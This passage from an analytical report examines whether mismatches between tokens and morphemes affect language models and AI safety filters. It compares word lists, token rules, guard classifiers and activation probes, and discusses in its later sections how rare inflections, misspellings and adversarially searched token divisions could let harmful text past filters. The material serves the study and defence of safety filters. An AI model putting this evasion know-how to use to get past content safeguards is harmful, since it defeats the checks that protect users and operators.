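The two measures compare boundaries. In boo|k|s, the boundary before the plural is correct, even though the stem "book" is split in two. A stricter measure counts the tokens that are morphemes. Only "s" is one, so precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

When a tokeniser keeps a word such as "books" whole, there is no boundary to assess. Researchers can count the word as correct, because the tokeniser has not cut it in the wrong place, or leave it out. Arnett and colleagues recommend leaving such words out and giving more weight to frequent words, because those settings predicted language models' performance slightly better.

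To build their reference lists, they compared each word in texts that linguists had already annotated with its dictionary form. "Launched" has the dictionary form "launch", so the reference division is launch|ed. They dropped irregular forms, for which this method gives nonsense. For example, the Afrikaans for "to be" is "wees" and its present tense is "is", so the method would have identified "s" as the stem. The lists mostly cover inflections inside single written words, so they are better evidence about affixes than about clitics such as the English 's.

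### Results for 70 languages

Arnett and colleagues scored the tokenisers of five language models. Averaged over the languages, the results were low.

| Model | Boundary precision | Boundary recall |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| XGLM | 0.23 | 0.52 |

Even XGLM, which has a Unigram tokeniser, made more than three wrong cuts for every correct one. Llama 2 found the most morpheme boundaries, but Arnett and colleagues attribute this to splitting words too often. For some scripts, the Llama tokenisers divide words into characters or into the bytes of a character. In Georgian, Llama 2 had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11.

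English does far better than most other languages, as the precision scores of two of the models show.

| Language | Llama 3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| German | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Finnish | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Basque | 0.11 | 0.26 |

(These scores are comparable with one another but probably not with the averages above. Most of XGLM's scores by language are well over 0.23, which suggests different settings or weights.)

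Judging tokenisers by their treatment of English therefore underestimates the mismatch. With Llama 3, more than half of the cuts inside the English test words fell on a morpheme boundary, but only 7% did in German, even though the two languages are closely related and both form plurals and past tenses largely with endings. A likely reason is that developers build these vocabularies mainly from English text, so English stems and endings are common enough to become tokens. XGLM's much better score for German shows that the language itself does not explain Llama 3's low score.

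The method leaves out some languages for which the question is hardest. In Arabic, the consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing, and the vowels between them make "kataba" ("he wrote") or "kātib" ("writer"). The root is not a continuous string, so cutting the word into pieces cannot separate it from the vowels. Arnett and colleagues report that too few suitable words remained for the Semitic languages (Amharic, Arabic and Hebrew), although Hebrew appears in their detailed results. They also set out to exclude languages such as Vietnamese, whose words have few endings. The averages therefore describe languages in which morphemes mostly follow one another, and where a tokeniser could in principle get every boundary right.

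### How much the scores depend on the method

Putting a space before a word can change a tokeniser's score for matching morphemes more than switching tokenisers would. Most tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so their vocabularies often contain the same word with and without a leading space. Land and Meister (2026) found 5,178 words that cl100k keeps whole in one form and splits in the other. A tokeniser may, for example, have a single token for "together" after a space but split it into to|gether after a bracket. Capitals add more forms. The most common English words that cl100k keeps whole have an average of 4.2 separate tokens for their different forms, and 771 words have six.

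The usual alignment test presents words without a space in front, though most words in running text have one. Land and Meister tested a plain BPE tokeniser on English this way, and it scored 0.19 when they counted whole words as correct. When they put a space before each test word, far more of the words were single tokens, and the same tokeniser scored 0.70. When they left out whole words, the space made little difference (0.11 without it and 0.13 with it).

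The low averages for the 70 languages accurately describe how tokenisers treat the words they split, but in ordinary English text a tokeniser leaves a great many words whole. A single-token word has no misplaced boundary, but it also has no boundary between stem and ending, so "cats" and "cat" may be as unrelated in the vocabulary as "cats" and "dog".

The number of cuts also affects the scores. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found that tokenisers for two languages matched morphemes better than tokenisers for one. This is probably because two languages that share a vocabulary each get fewer long tokens, so the tokeniser has to split more words and has more chances to cut at a morpheme boundary.

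Reference lists are another source of error, since linguists do not always divide words the same way. Stephen and Libovický point out that one German database divides "Wolkenkratzer" ("skyscraper") into four morphemes, Wolke|n|kratz|er, while another leaves it whole. A tokeniser that divides the word would score well against the first database and badly against the second.

One proposed measure needs no reference divisions of words into morphemes. It uses lists that give the grammatical features of each word, such as "verb, present, plural", which exist for 169 languages. A statistical method borrowed from machine translation estimates how strongly each token predicts each feature. The score is high when tokens repeatedly occur with particular features, as "-ed" does with "past" if it is a token of its own, and low when the tokens are arbitrary fragments that predict no particular feature.

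The new scores agreed well with boundary recall in most of the ten languages, but poorly with precision. For English, the relation with precision was mostly negative, so tokenisers with more accurate cuts tended to score lower. The measure is useful for languages that have no reference lists, but researchers still need to check for excessive cutting.

### Alignment and the performance of models

Arnett and colleagues tested whether models understand text better when their tokens match morphemes. They compared their alignment scores with published results for the same models on seven tasks, including tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. Alignment accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in results when measured by recall (R² = 0.024) and 0.5% when measured by precision (R² = 0.005). The correlation was negative, so better alignment went with slightly worse performance.

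These results do not show that matching morphemes does harm, because the models compared differ in much besides their tokenisers. The negative correlation for recall may also be due to scarce training data. A language that is rare in the training data tends to get few tokens of its own, so the tokeniser cuts its words into tiny pieces, which raises recall, and the model performs badly for lack of data. Arnett and colleagues allowed for the amount of training data in part of their analysis, but relied on estimates for several models. They do not regard their results as conclusive.

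A fairer test is to train models that are identical except for the tokeniser. Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) did this in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, with 72 small models of Telugu, Hindi and English. Telugu, a language of southern India, builds long words out of many morphemes, so alignment between tokens and morphemes is most likely to matter there. Some of the tokenisers first divided words with a program designed to find morphemes, then applied BPE or Unigram to the pieces.

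In Telugu, better alignment was moderately correlated with better results (0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation). After the researchers allowed for the type of tokeniser, alignment still helped with tasks that depend on syntax, such as labelling nouns and verbs or working out which word depends on which, but it made no clear difference to the other tasks.

The choice of method mattered much more. With the largest vocabulary, models with a plain Unigram tokeniser averaged 77.29 points across the Telugu tasks, against 65.78 for plain BPE. BPE was hardly better than cutting the text into single characters, which scored 65.65. Dividing words into likely morphemes before tokenising raised BPE's score to 67.29 but lowered Unigram's to 75.64. The drop suggests that alignment with morphemes was not the main reason for Unigram's success.

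The Telugu results are stronger evidence about cause and effect than the survey of 70 languages, because the researchers controlled the training. But the detailed analysis, which Vemula and colleagues call exploratory, covered only 18 combinations of tokeniser and vocabulary size, and each model had 8.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), a tiny fraction of what commercial models have. The two studies are compatible if alignment gives a small advantage on grammatical tasks that is obscured by the larger differences between unrelated models.

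Arabic provides a different kind of test because its reference divisions are harder to define. *Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could produce Arabic words from a root and a pattern of vowels, and compared the results with how closely each model's tokens matched the morphemes. Some models could form the words even though their tokens did not match the morphemes, and well-aligned tokens did not guarantee success.

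Larger experiments confirm that the choice of tokeniser matters, but they do not show that morphemes play a special role. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenisers by training a model of 1.27 billion parameters with each and measuring how well it predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokeniser made a difference in every language, but the effect varied between languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenisers predicted text best in at least one language.

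Meister and colleagues also used nine simple statistics, such as how many tokens a text requires and how evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary, to try to predict which of two tokenisers would give the better model. With the statistics measured separately for each language, their predictions were right 89% of the time. This shows that one can predict a good deal without considering morphemes, but it does not prove that alignment with morphemes is irrelevant, since none of the nine statistics measured it.

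Land and Meister's work on spaces supports the same conclusion. They put a marker at both edges of every word, an idea they took from attempts to reconstruct the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude models. The marker replaces the space, so "together" has the same tokens after a bracket as in the middle of a sentence. Models with these markers predicted text better in English, by about 1%, and in Russian, but not in Korean.

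The alignment scores of the English tokenisers do not help explain the model's improvement, because whether the markers raised or lowered the scores depends on the scoring rule. With BPE, the markers raised the score from 0.19 to about 0.65 if whole words count as correct, but lowered it from 0.11 to 0.05 if they do not. Land and Meister suggest that the model benefits from seeing each word in a single form, because it can then learn from all the word's occurrences together, but they could not separate this from the effect of marking the boundaries.

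That suggestion may also explain why bad boundaries do so little damage. If a tokeniser always cuts "cats" as c|ats, the same two tokens appear together in thousands of sentences about cats, and a model can learn what they mean together. People similarly learn "understand" as a whole rather than working it out from "under" and "stand". The damage occurs with rare words, which a model has had little chance to learn as wholes, and in grammatical tasks such as those in Telugu.

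Step 2 is therefore correct that tokens often fail to match morphemes, and in most languages the mismatch is much larger than in English. But the size of the mismatch alone does not predict how well a model interprets a text. This supports step 4 in one respect, because a language model may still interpret a harmful message correctly when its words are split in odd places. Whether a filter misses the same message depends on what it checks for, and many filters do not use the model's tokens.

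## What different safety filters treat as a unit

According to step 3 of the argument, some filters work by looking for particular words or tokens. Lists of banned words do this, but the filters against dangerous uses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described in 2026 are trained classifiers, which do not match units against a list. How much a filter depends on word or token boundaries varies with what it inspects.

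| Filter | What it receives | How it decides | Dependence on boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | Letters and other characters | Blocks the text if a listed string occurs | Strict: a word boundary or a single letter can undo a match |
| Token rule | Token numbers | Blocks the text if a listed number or series of numbers occurs | Strict: the tokeniser's cuts determine which numbers occur |
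| Text classifier | The text as a series of tokens | Computes a score or writes a label | Loose: training can teach it that different divisions mean the same |
| Activation classifier | The protected model's internal states | Computes a score and compares it with a threshold | Loose: the model has already combined the tokens |

The two kinds of rule depend strictly on their units because each rule checks for items on a list. A listed item either occurs or does not, and the rule ignores the rest of the message. A rule that looks for the token "cat" fails when the tokeniser divides "cats" as c|ats, even if the whole message is about cats. A classifier trained on enough sentences about cats can classify c|ats and cat|s the same way.

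### Seven forms of a Turkish word

Suppose an operator wants to block mentions of books in Turkish, where "book" is "kitap". Turkish speakers build words by adding endings one after another, so a blocking rule has to handle many ordinary forms of the word. Seven are enough to show the difficulty.

| Form | Meaning | Whole word "kitap" | Letters k-i-t-a-p anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitap | book | finds | finds |
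| kitaplar | books | misses | finds |
| kitapta | in the book | misses | finds |
| kitabı | the book (as an object) | misses | misses |
| kitabım | my book | misses | misses |
| kitapmış | apparently a book | misses | finds |
| kitap mı | a book? | finds | finds |

The whole-word rule finds two of the seven forms, and the search for letters finds five. The search misses "kitabı" and "kitabım" because the final p of "kitap" becomes b before an ending that starts with a vowel. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (Altinok, 2025) gives a similar example with "havuç" ("carrot"), whose final ç stays the same in "havuçta" ("in the carrot") but becomes c in "havucu" ("the carrot", as an object).

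Endings change too. *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)* (Raja, 2026), a proposal for grammar-based tokenisers, lists -de, -da, -te and -ta as variants of the Turkish ending for "in". These variants don't affect a rule that looks only for the stem. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), a study of how well ChatGPT handles word forms, describes such sound changes in Turkish as deterministic, so a programmer can write rules for them.

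Two of the seven forms contain clitics, here meaning elements that can attach to more than one class of word. The question marker "mı" and the hearsay marker "-mış" in "kitapmış" can both follow adjectives as well as nouns. Turkish writers put a space before "mı" but usually join "-mış" to the word before it, so the whole-word rule finds "kitap" in "kitap mı" but misses it in "kitapmış". The rule also finds "kitap" in the more formal spelling "kitap imiş", where the hearsay marker is a separate word. As with the Spanish pronouns, the result depends on how the ending is spelled, not on how linguists classify it.

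Turkish names are easier to find because writers put an apostrophe before a name's endings. A Python-style whole-word search for "Ankara" finds "Ankara'dır" ("is Ankara"), but a search that uses Unicode's default word boundaries does not.

All of these are ordinary misses. People write "kitabım" because it is the normal way to say "my book".

### How many forms a list would need

The operator could add the missing forms to the list, as the owner of the dog forum could add "cats", but this takes much longer in Turkish. A Turkish noun can have more than 100 inflected forms and a verb even more, according to *Mukayese* (2022), a collection of tests for software that processes Turkish. A list of 50 banned nouns could therefore grow to more than 5,000 entries.

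Written words in Altinok's TrGLUE, a set of tests of how well models understand Turkish, contain 2.25 morphemes on average, which gives an idea of how common endings are in running text. The median is two, but at least one word in twenty has five or more. Altinok also counted 1,095 distinct bundles of inflectional features, which are combinations such as "noun, plural, in" for "kitaplarda" ("in the books"). This total includes verbs and other word classes, so no single noun has 1,095 forms.

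Comparing written words with dictionary words gives a more direct estimate of what a list would miss. TrGLUE's question pairs from Turkish websites contain about 112,000 different written words but only 42,000 dictionary words, so at least 62% of the written words are not in their dictionary form. The English counterpart has 175,000 written words and 157,000 dictionary words, so the minimum is 10%. The difference is smaller for film reviews, where the minimum is 22% in TrGLUE and 17% in the English reviews.

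These figures come from automatic word-analysis software and describe language in general, not text that a filter should block. Still, they show why an operator who tests a word list in English may greatly overestimate how well it will work in Turkish.

Raja's experiment with Tamil, another language with long chains of endings, shows how much a list of whole forms can cover. The vocabulary had 32,991 entries, around 20,000 of them whole words. Looking up the whole word succeeded for 35.5% of 483,313 different words from Tamil Wikipedia, and dividing the word into a root and endings worked for another 55.5%. The rest were mainly names, technical terms and words borrowed from other languages. On a sample with more common words, whole-word lookup succeeded for 54.8%.

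Raja was testing a tokeniser, not a filter, and an operator doesn't need to list all the words of a language. But the figure was low because people keep combining known roots and endings in ways that no list contains, and that affects filters too.

### What a stem-based rule would catch

A stem-based rule is a simple morpheme-aware filter. It needs a dictionary of stems, a catalogue of endings and rules for sound changes. For "kitabım", the filter removes "-ım" ("my"), changes the b back to p, and finds "kitap" in its dictionary. It finds all seven forms if its catalogue includes their endings.

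Other words are harder to settle. "Kitapçı" (bookseller), "kitaplık" (bookcase) and "kitapçık" (booklet) all contain "kitap" and an ending, but the endings create new words with their own dictionary entries. Linguists call this derivation. The endings in "kitaplar" and "kitabım" instead produce forms of the same word, which is inflection.

If the software removes only inflectional endings, it treats "kitapçı" (bookseller) as a separate stem and lets it through. If it also removes derivational endings, it reduces the word to "kitap" (book) and blocks it. Both analyses are grammatically sound, so the operator has to choose between them, and the choice can differ from word to word. An operator who wants no mention of books would probably block "booklet" but might allow "bookcase". The owner of the dog forum would face the same decision with "cattery" and "catty". Both words come from "cat",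 but only "cattery" reliably refers to cats.

Some words can be divided in more than one way. *Using a Corpus for Teaching Turkish Morphology* reports that Turkish words have two possible analyses on average. The ambiguity often makes no difference to a filter. "Kitabı" can mean "the book" or "his book", but the stem is "kitap" either way. "Koyun", however, has two possible stems. It can be the word for "sheep", or "koy" ("bay") with an ending that means "of". A filter that blocks mentions of sheep would need the rest of the sentence to tell which is meant.

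### The Scunthorpe problem

In English, the most famous failures of string rules are false alarms. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in Scunthorpe, in northern England, from opening accounts because its filter found an obscene word in the town's name. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. The forum rule that blocks "concatenate" is another example.

Searching for whole words solves the problem for Scunthorpe, but the filter then misses plurals. It also still raises false alarms when it matches a whole word that has another meaning. If the forum's rule ignores capitals, as such rules often do, it will block a member who writes that her dog needs a CAT scan. A stem-based rule would make the same mistake unless it also used the context.

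The Turkish example shows how misses and false alarms trade off. The operator might want to block the seven forms of "kitap" but allow "kitapçı", "kitaplık" and "kitabe", a word for an inscription. To catch "kitabı" and "kitabım", the operator could also search for the letters k-i-t-a-b, but this would block "kitabe" too.

| Rule | Forms of "kitap" missed, of 7 | Harmless words blocked, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
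| The whole word "kitap" | 5 | 0 |
| The letters "kitap" | 2 | 2 |
| The letters "kitap" or "kitab" | 0 | 3 |
| The stem "kitap", removing only inflection | 0 | 0 |

Among the three rules that use only letters, fewer misses come with more false alarms. The stem-based rule avoids this trade-off because it also uses each word's stem. Its perfect score is weak evidence on its own, because the test covers only ten hand-picked words and assumes that the software analyses each one correctly.

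Operators can also repair a string rule with a list of exceptions. Adding "Scunthorpe" is quick, but someone usually has to run into the false alarm first. How far to loosen a rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A forum owner may tolerate a few banned words getting through, while an operator trying to keep out instructions for a crime may prefer to block some harmless messages.

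Safety filters still use lists alongside newer methods, as in the word filter from Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess content in real time, together with blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material. These blocklists are only weak evidence for word matching, because such lists can also contain web addresses or digital fingerprints of known images.

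### Rules that match token numbers

A tokeniser gives every token in its vocabulary a number, and a language model receives these numbers rather than the letters. Some programming interfaces let developers use the numbers to block particular tokens from a model's output. A developer could try to keep the word "cat" out of a chatbot's answers this way.

One token number is rarely enough to cover a word, because "Cat" and "cat" after a space usually have their own numbers, as does "cats" if it is a single token.

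Token rules also produce false alarms. Forbidding "ill" would block "illogical" too if the tokeniser starts that word with the same token. A developer who changes to a model with a different vocabulary also has to rewrite the list, because the old token numbers now stand for other strings.

A token rule is therefore the clearest case of a filter that fails because tokens do not match morphemes, but it is also the hardest to find in practice. None of the filters against dangerous uses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe matches token numbers, so the mismatch in step 2 of the argument from clitics matters mainly through its less direct effect on classifiers.

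### Classifiers that receive the text

Guard models, such as the GLiGuard classifier mentioned earlier, receive the text itself. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among the available models, and also mentions moderation APIs such as OpenAI's.

A guard model has a tokeniser, so token boundaries affect its input. Its first layer turns each token number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and later layers combine the vectors of different tokens. In training, the software compares the model's answer with the correct label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Suppose the training data for the dog forum contains many messages with "cat", "cats" and "cat's", all labelled "block". The model can learn to give all these messages a high score without a list of tokens to look for, even if the tokeniser divides the three forms in unrelated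 ways.

The classifier can also use the surrounding words, so it may learn to allow the phrase "CAT scan". But because it learns only from data, it may inaccurately score forms and languages that are rare in its training text. X-Guard, for instance, labelled 97.2% of its English test items correctly but only 70.4% across 132 languages.

X-Guard is unusual in translating text from other languages into English before assessing its safety. One module identifies the language, and a second translates the text. The safety model then writes an assessment, a label and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the categories it violates. A correct translation of "kitabım" would reach the safety model as "my book", with the Turkish ending turned into a separate English word. Dividing Turkish words is still difficult, but the translation module now has to do it. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in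 several languages to translation failures.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes classifiers that make decisions by reasoning from a written policy. With such a classifier, the operator of the Turkish filter could write that booklets count as books and bookshops do not, without identifying the endings that distinguish them. The operator would still have to decide how the policy treats derived words, but could make that decision in terms of meaning. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than these models.

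Other classifiers treat a whole conversation as the unit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that assesses a model's answer together with the user's prompt. An earlier version examined answers on their own, which can fail if the prompt gives an innocent word a special meaning. For example, if a forum member has announced that "the neighbours" will stand for cats, someone who hasn't read the announcement can't tell that a reply about feeding the neighbours is about cats, however they divide the reply into words or morphemes.

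### Classifiers that read the model's internal states

While a language model processes text, it computes a vector for every token at every layer. These vectors, called activations or hidden states, contain information about the token and the text before it. An activation classifier, or probe, is a small program that checks these vectors for signs of harmful content. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

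Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each token's vector by a set of learned weights, which gives one score per token, and takes the average. For n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ, weights w and an adjustment b, the result is

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b.

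A standard function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes.

Averaging token scores works badly for long texts. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 concern a forbidden subject and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The harmless tokens outweigh the rest, and the average is −0.94. One of the Google probes instead takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which in this example is 5.

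Cunningham and colleagues also average over neighbouring tokens when they train their probe, but they do so to reduce false alarms. Without averaging, one token with a misleadingly high score could cause a whole conversation to be flagged. Their probe differs in this respect from a word list, which needs only one match to flag a text.

Probes still depend slightly on token boundaries, because the stretches have a fixed length in tokens. According to Raja, the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 uses about 1.2 tokens per word for English and an estimated 2.2 for Turkish. At those rates, ten tokens hold about eight English words but four or five Turkish ones. This difference may have little effect on accuracy, since each vector also reflects the text before the stretch.

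More importantly for the argument from clitics, a probe on a user's prompt works with the model's own interpretation of it. A string rule fails on "kitabım" because it compares letters, while the model has learnt what the word means. If the model has recognised that the word refers to a book, its activations probably contain some trace of that, however the tokeniser cut the word. The probe must still have learnt to detect that trace, and a message unlike anything in the probe's training data may leave a different one.

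### Several filters in a row

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its models in July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models. If the activations suggest that an answer is about to become harmful, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check examines the content, then continues or ends the answer depending on the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes the same method for a more capable model.

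Both models also have a second system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects. If it does, a slower model that reasons about safety decides whether to block the response. A false alarm by the fast classifier therefore uses some computing time but does not necessarily inconvenience the user.

Google's researchers tested a similar arrangement, in which a probe classifies prompts that score clearly high or low and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. In one test, the probe passed on 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Anthropic's researchers tried their own combination of probes and text classifiers on real traffic in a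 shadow deployment, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

A classifier also trades misses against false alarms, but its developer can adjust the balance by moving a threshold instead of rewriting a list. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold above all to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity classifiers have a wide safety margin and will block some harmless requests (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

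According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company combines such classifiers with training the model to refuse and with later searches for misuse. In a system like this, a harmful message that gets past a word list by using a plural must still get past a classifier that does not depend on exact words, and then past a model trained to refuse.

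## Which mismatches let harmful text through

According to step 4 of the argument, a harmful meaning can appear in units that the reader recognises but the filter does not. This is plainly true of string rules, such as the forum's whole-word rule, which misses "cats". It is less clearly true of trained classifiers, which can learn what the token sequence c|ats means.

Any of three mismatches could let a message past a classifier. The tokens may not match the morphemes, as in c|ats. There may be a recognition gap, where the reader understands something that the classifier fails to recognise. Or the tokeniser may divide a word one way in the classifier's training data and another way in the text being classified. This can happen in ordinary text, because the character before a word can change how a tokeniser divides it.

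By definition, every evasion involves a recognition gap, in which the reader understands a message that the filter let through. We don't yet know whether badly placed or unfamiliar token boundaries cause these gaps.

### Arbitrary tokens and perfect morphemes

Suppose the forum adds a chatbot that answers members' questions and a classifier that checks each question first. Both use the same tokeniser, which ignores grammar when it splits words, so nearly every boundary is wrong by a linguist's standard. Both receive "cats" as c|ats and "kittens" as ki|tte|ns. They have also learnt equally well from the same text. If the chatbot can interpret a question about cats, the classifier can recognise it too and block it, so the misplaced boundaries don't help any question about cats get an answer.

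Bad token boundaries could still leave some words unlearnt. Suppose members have 100 ways to mention cats, and the classifier and the chatbot both fail to understand the same 10. The classifier lets those 10 through, but the chatbot can't answer them. If the two sets of 10 didn't overlap, the chatbot would understand every form that the classifier missed. Each program recognises 90 of the 100 forms in both cases, so equal average scores don't rule out forms that only the chatbot understands.

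The example depends heavily on the two programs having learnt equally. A real filter may be a smaller model than the one it protects, and it has to learn what the operator forbids as well as what words mean. The reader may also be a person, as when a filter checks a chatbot's answers. People do not read tokens, so a bad boundary could make the filter miss harmful text that a person still understands.

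Suppose the owner replaces the classifier with a filter whose dictionary contains every English morpheme and which always divides words correctly. A member who is bad at spelling writes "kiten" for "kitten". That stem isn't in the dictionary, so the filter treats the word as unknown and lets the message through. The other members understand it at once. This is a recognition gap, although the filter put no boundary in the wrong place.

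If a perfect filter is one that identifies the morpheme behind the misspelling, as the members do, then "perfect morphemes" just means recognising whatever the reader recognises. Such a filter would match the reader by definition, so its success would not be evidence about where to cut words.

A mismatch between tokens and morphemes can help harmful text get past a filter, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Attributing a particular miss to the mismatch would take an experiment showing that the filter failed to learn a form because of how the tokeniser divided it, and that the reader still understood the form.

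### Common clitics, rare forms and deliberate alterations

The main objection to the analogy between clitics and evasion is that clitics follow grammar, while deliberate alterations need not. The possessive 's attaches to any noun, so it appears constantly in a classifier's training data. If "don't" has appeared in thousands of training sentences, it makes no difference to the classifier whether n't is a clitic or an affix. But someone who alters a word on purpose can choose a form that has never appeared anywhere. On this view, we can learn little about clitics from experiments with altered text, or about altered text from the trouble linguists have with clitics.

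The best reply is that grammar also produces forms that a classifier has never seen. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026), a test of Modern Greek word forms, points out that a Greek verb has on the order of a hundred forms, far too many for a model to learn one by one. The test therefore uses mostly uncommon words, so that a model can't succeed just by remembering. A word counts as low-frequency if it occurs at most about once in a million words of subtitles.

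Upadhayay and Behzadan trained the safety model in X-Guard on about 100,000 texts. For a Greek guard model, the same number of texts at 20 words each would provide roughly two million words of training data. A verb that occurs once in a million words would appear about twice, in at most two of its hundred forms. At least 98 forms would be missing from the safety training, just as a misspelling might be, although any Greek speaker would understand them.

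This makes the problem look worse than it probably is, because a guard model usually starts out as a general language model already trained on far more text. A rare verb form also has an ending that occurs on other verbs and a stem that occurs in more common forms of the same verb. A classifier can combine the two if its tokens preserve them, but this may be harder if the tokens cut across them. This is the most plausible way for a mismatch between tokens and morphemes to make a filter miss harmful text. The Telugu experiments give it limited support, since better alignment clearly helped only with syntax, and judging whether a message is harmful mostly doesn't depend on syntax.

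Perros and colleagues also found that open models were better at picking the correct Greek form from four candidates than at writing it. A filter only has to recognise forms, which is the easier task. But they also cite earlier tests in which models asked to inflect invented words sometimes inflected a common real word instead. A classifier that confused a rare word with a common one in this way could misjudge a message even if it had learnt the grammar.

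The reply shows that a grammatical form can be unfamiliar. But on this account the trouble comes from rarity, and clitics like the English 's are among the most common morphemes. The analogy therefore fits an unusual Greek verb form or a long Turkish word better than it fits "my friend's house", the kind of example that inspired it.

### Changing the tokens without changing the spelling

To find out whether segmentation causes failures by itself, researchers keep the spelling of a text and change only its division into tokens, which they can do by giving a model token numbers directly. Chatbot users normally can't do this, because they type text, which the tokeniser always divides in the same way. These experiments can identify a cause, but they do not show that someone who can only type text could exploit it.

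In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the text split into the usual tokens, then split at random into smaller tokens, then split into single characters. The models had not been trained on the last two kinds of split. The table shows the share of its usual performance that each model kept.

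| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Few morphemes are one letter long, so splitting text into single characters breaks up almost all of them. Qwen 2.5 still kept nine-tenths of its performance on text split this way, so a capable model can understand text without receiving morphemes as units. Weaker models lost more. OLMo 2's score on one set of science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6% when the text was split randomly. Losses also grew as the tokens became smaller.

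Zheng and colleagues then found that Llama 3.1 could usually identify an oddly divided word but could not reliably tell that it was spelt correctly. It got more than 90% right when asked to repeat such a word and correct any typing errors. But when it had to choose which of two words was misspelt, and the correctly spelt one had unusual tokens, it was right only 55.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

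The version of Llama 3.1 without chat training did about as well at repeating words (90.8%), but its answers to oddly divided questions were nonsense full of strange spellings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such a model continues the text in the same style and so imitates its apparent mistakes. Chat training separates the user's message from the answer, so a chat model can interpret a message that looks misspelt without copying its style.

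These results show that a strong chat model understands most text even when the tokens are unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues did not test guard models, so we don't know from this work whether filters are equally tolerant. If filters are less tolerant, there is a recognition gap between them and the chat model.

### Training on varied divisions

A model can lose much of this tolerance, or never acquire it, when its final training is narrow. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model of about one billion parameters to answer questions about the letters inside words. They trained one version on only the usual tokens and others on the same text with some tokens split at random, so that "revolution" might become re|v|ol|ution. They then tested every version on text with the usual tokens and on randomly divided text.

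| Random splits during training | Accuracy with usual tokens | Change with random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| One for every ten tokens | 93.8% | −4.8 points |
| One for every two tokens | 96.2% | −0.6 points |
| One for every token | 94.8% | +2.8 points |

The spelling was the same in every test, so the drop of 29.8 points comes only from how the words were divided into tokens. The drop almost disappears once the model has trained on varied divisions, even with the same vocabulary and words. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the divisions used in training and those used later can cause errors. Steger and colleagues did not record whether any of the divisions matched morphemes, but random ones would do so only by chance, and the model learnt to handle them.

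They also searched for the division of each question into tokens that lowered accuracy most. Accuracy then fell from 94% to 6.1% for the model trained only on the usual tokens, and to 69.6% for one trained on varied divisions. This search is closer to deliberate evasion than the random test, which corresponds to ordinary misses. A model that usually copes with odd divisions may still fail on one that somebody has searched for.

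Steger and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on how much a change of tokens can alter a model's output. For each input, take the division that changes the output most, among those that introduce at most k new tokens. The average size of this largest change is no more than

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k.

W is the table that turns each token's ID into a vector of d numbers, and ‖W‖ measures how much that table can stretch differences between tokens. C₁C₂ reflects how strongly the model's attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, reacts to small changes in its input. The limit grows with the square root of k, so four times as many new tokens only double it.

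The formula does not take morphemes into account. Replacing the single token "cats" with either cat|s or c|ats introduces two new tokens, so the limit is the same for both, although only cat|s splits the word at a morpheme boundary.

The proof covers a simplified one-layer model, and its upper limit does not predict how often a model will make mistakes. Training can lower the limit only by changing the weights that determine ‖W‖ and C₁C₂. Consistent with this, Steger and colleagues found that different ways of splitting the same word produced more similar vectors after training on varied tokens.

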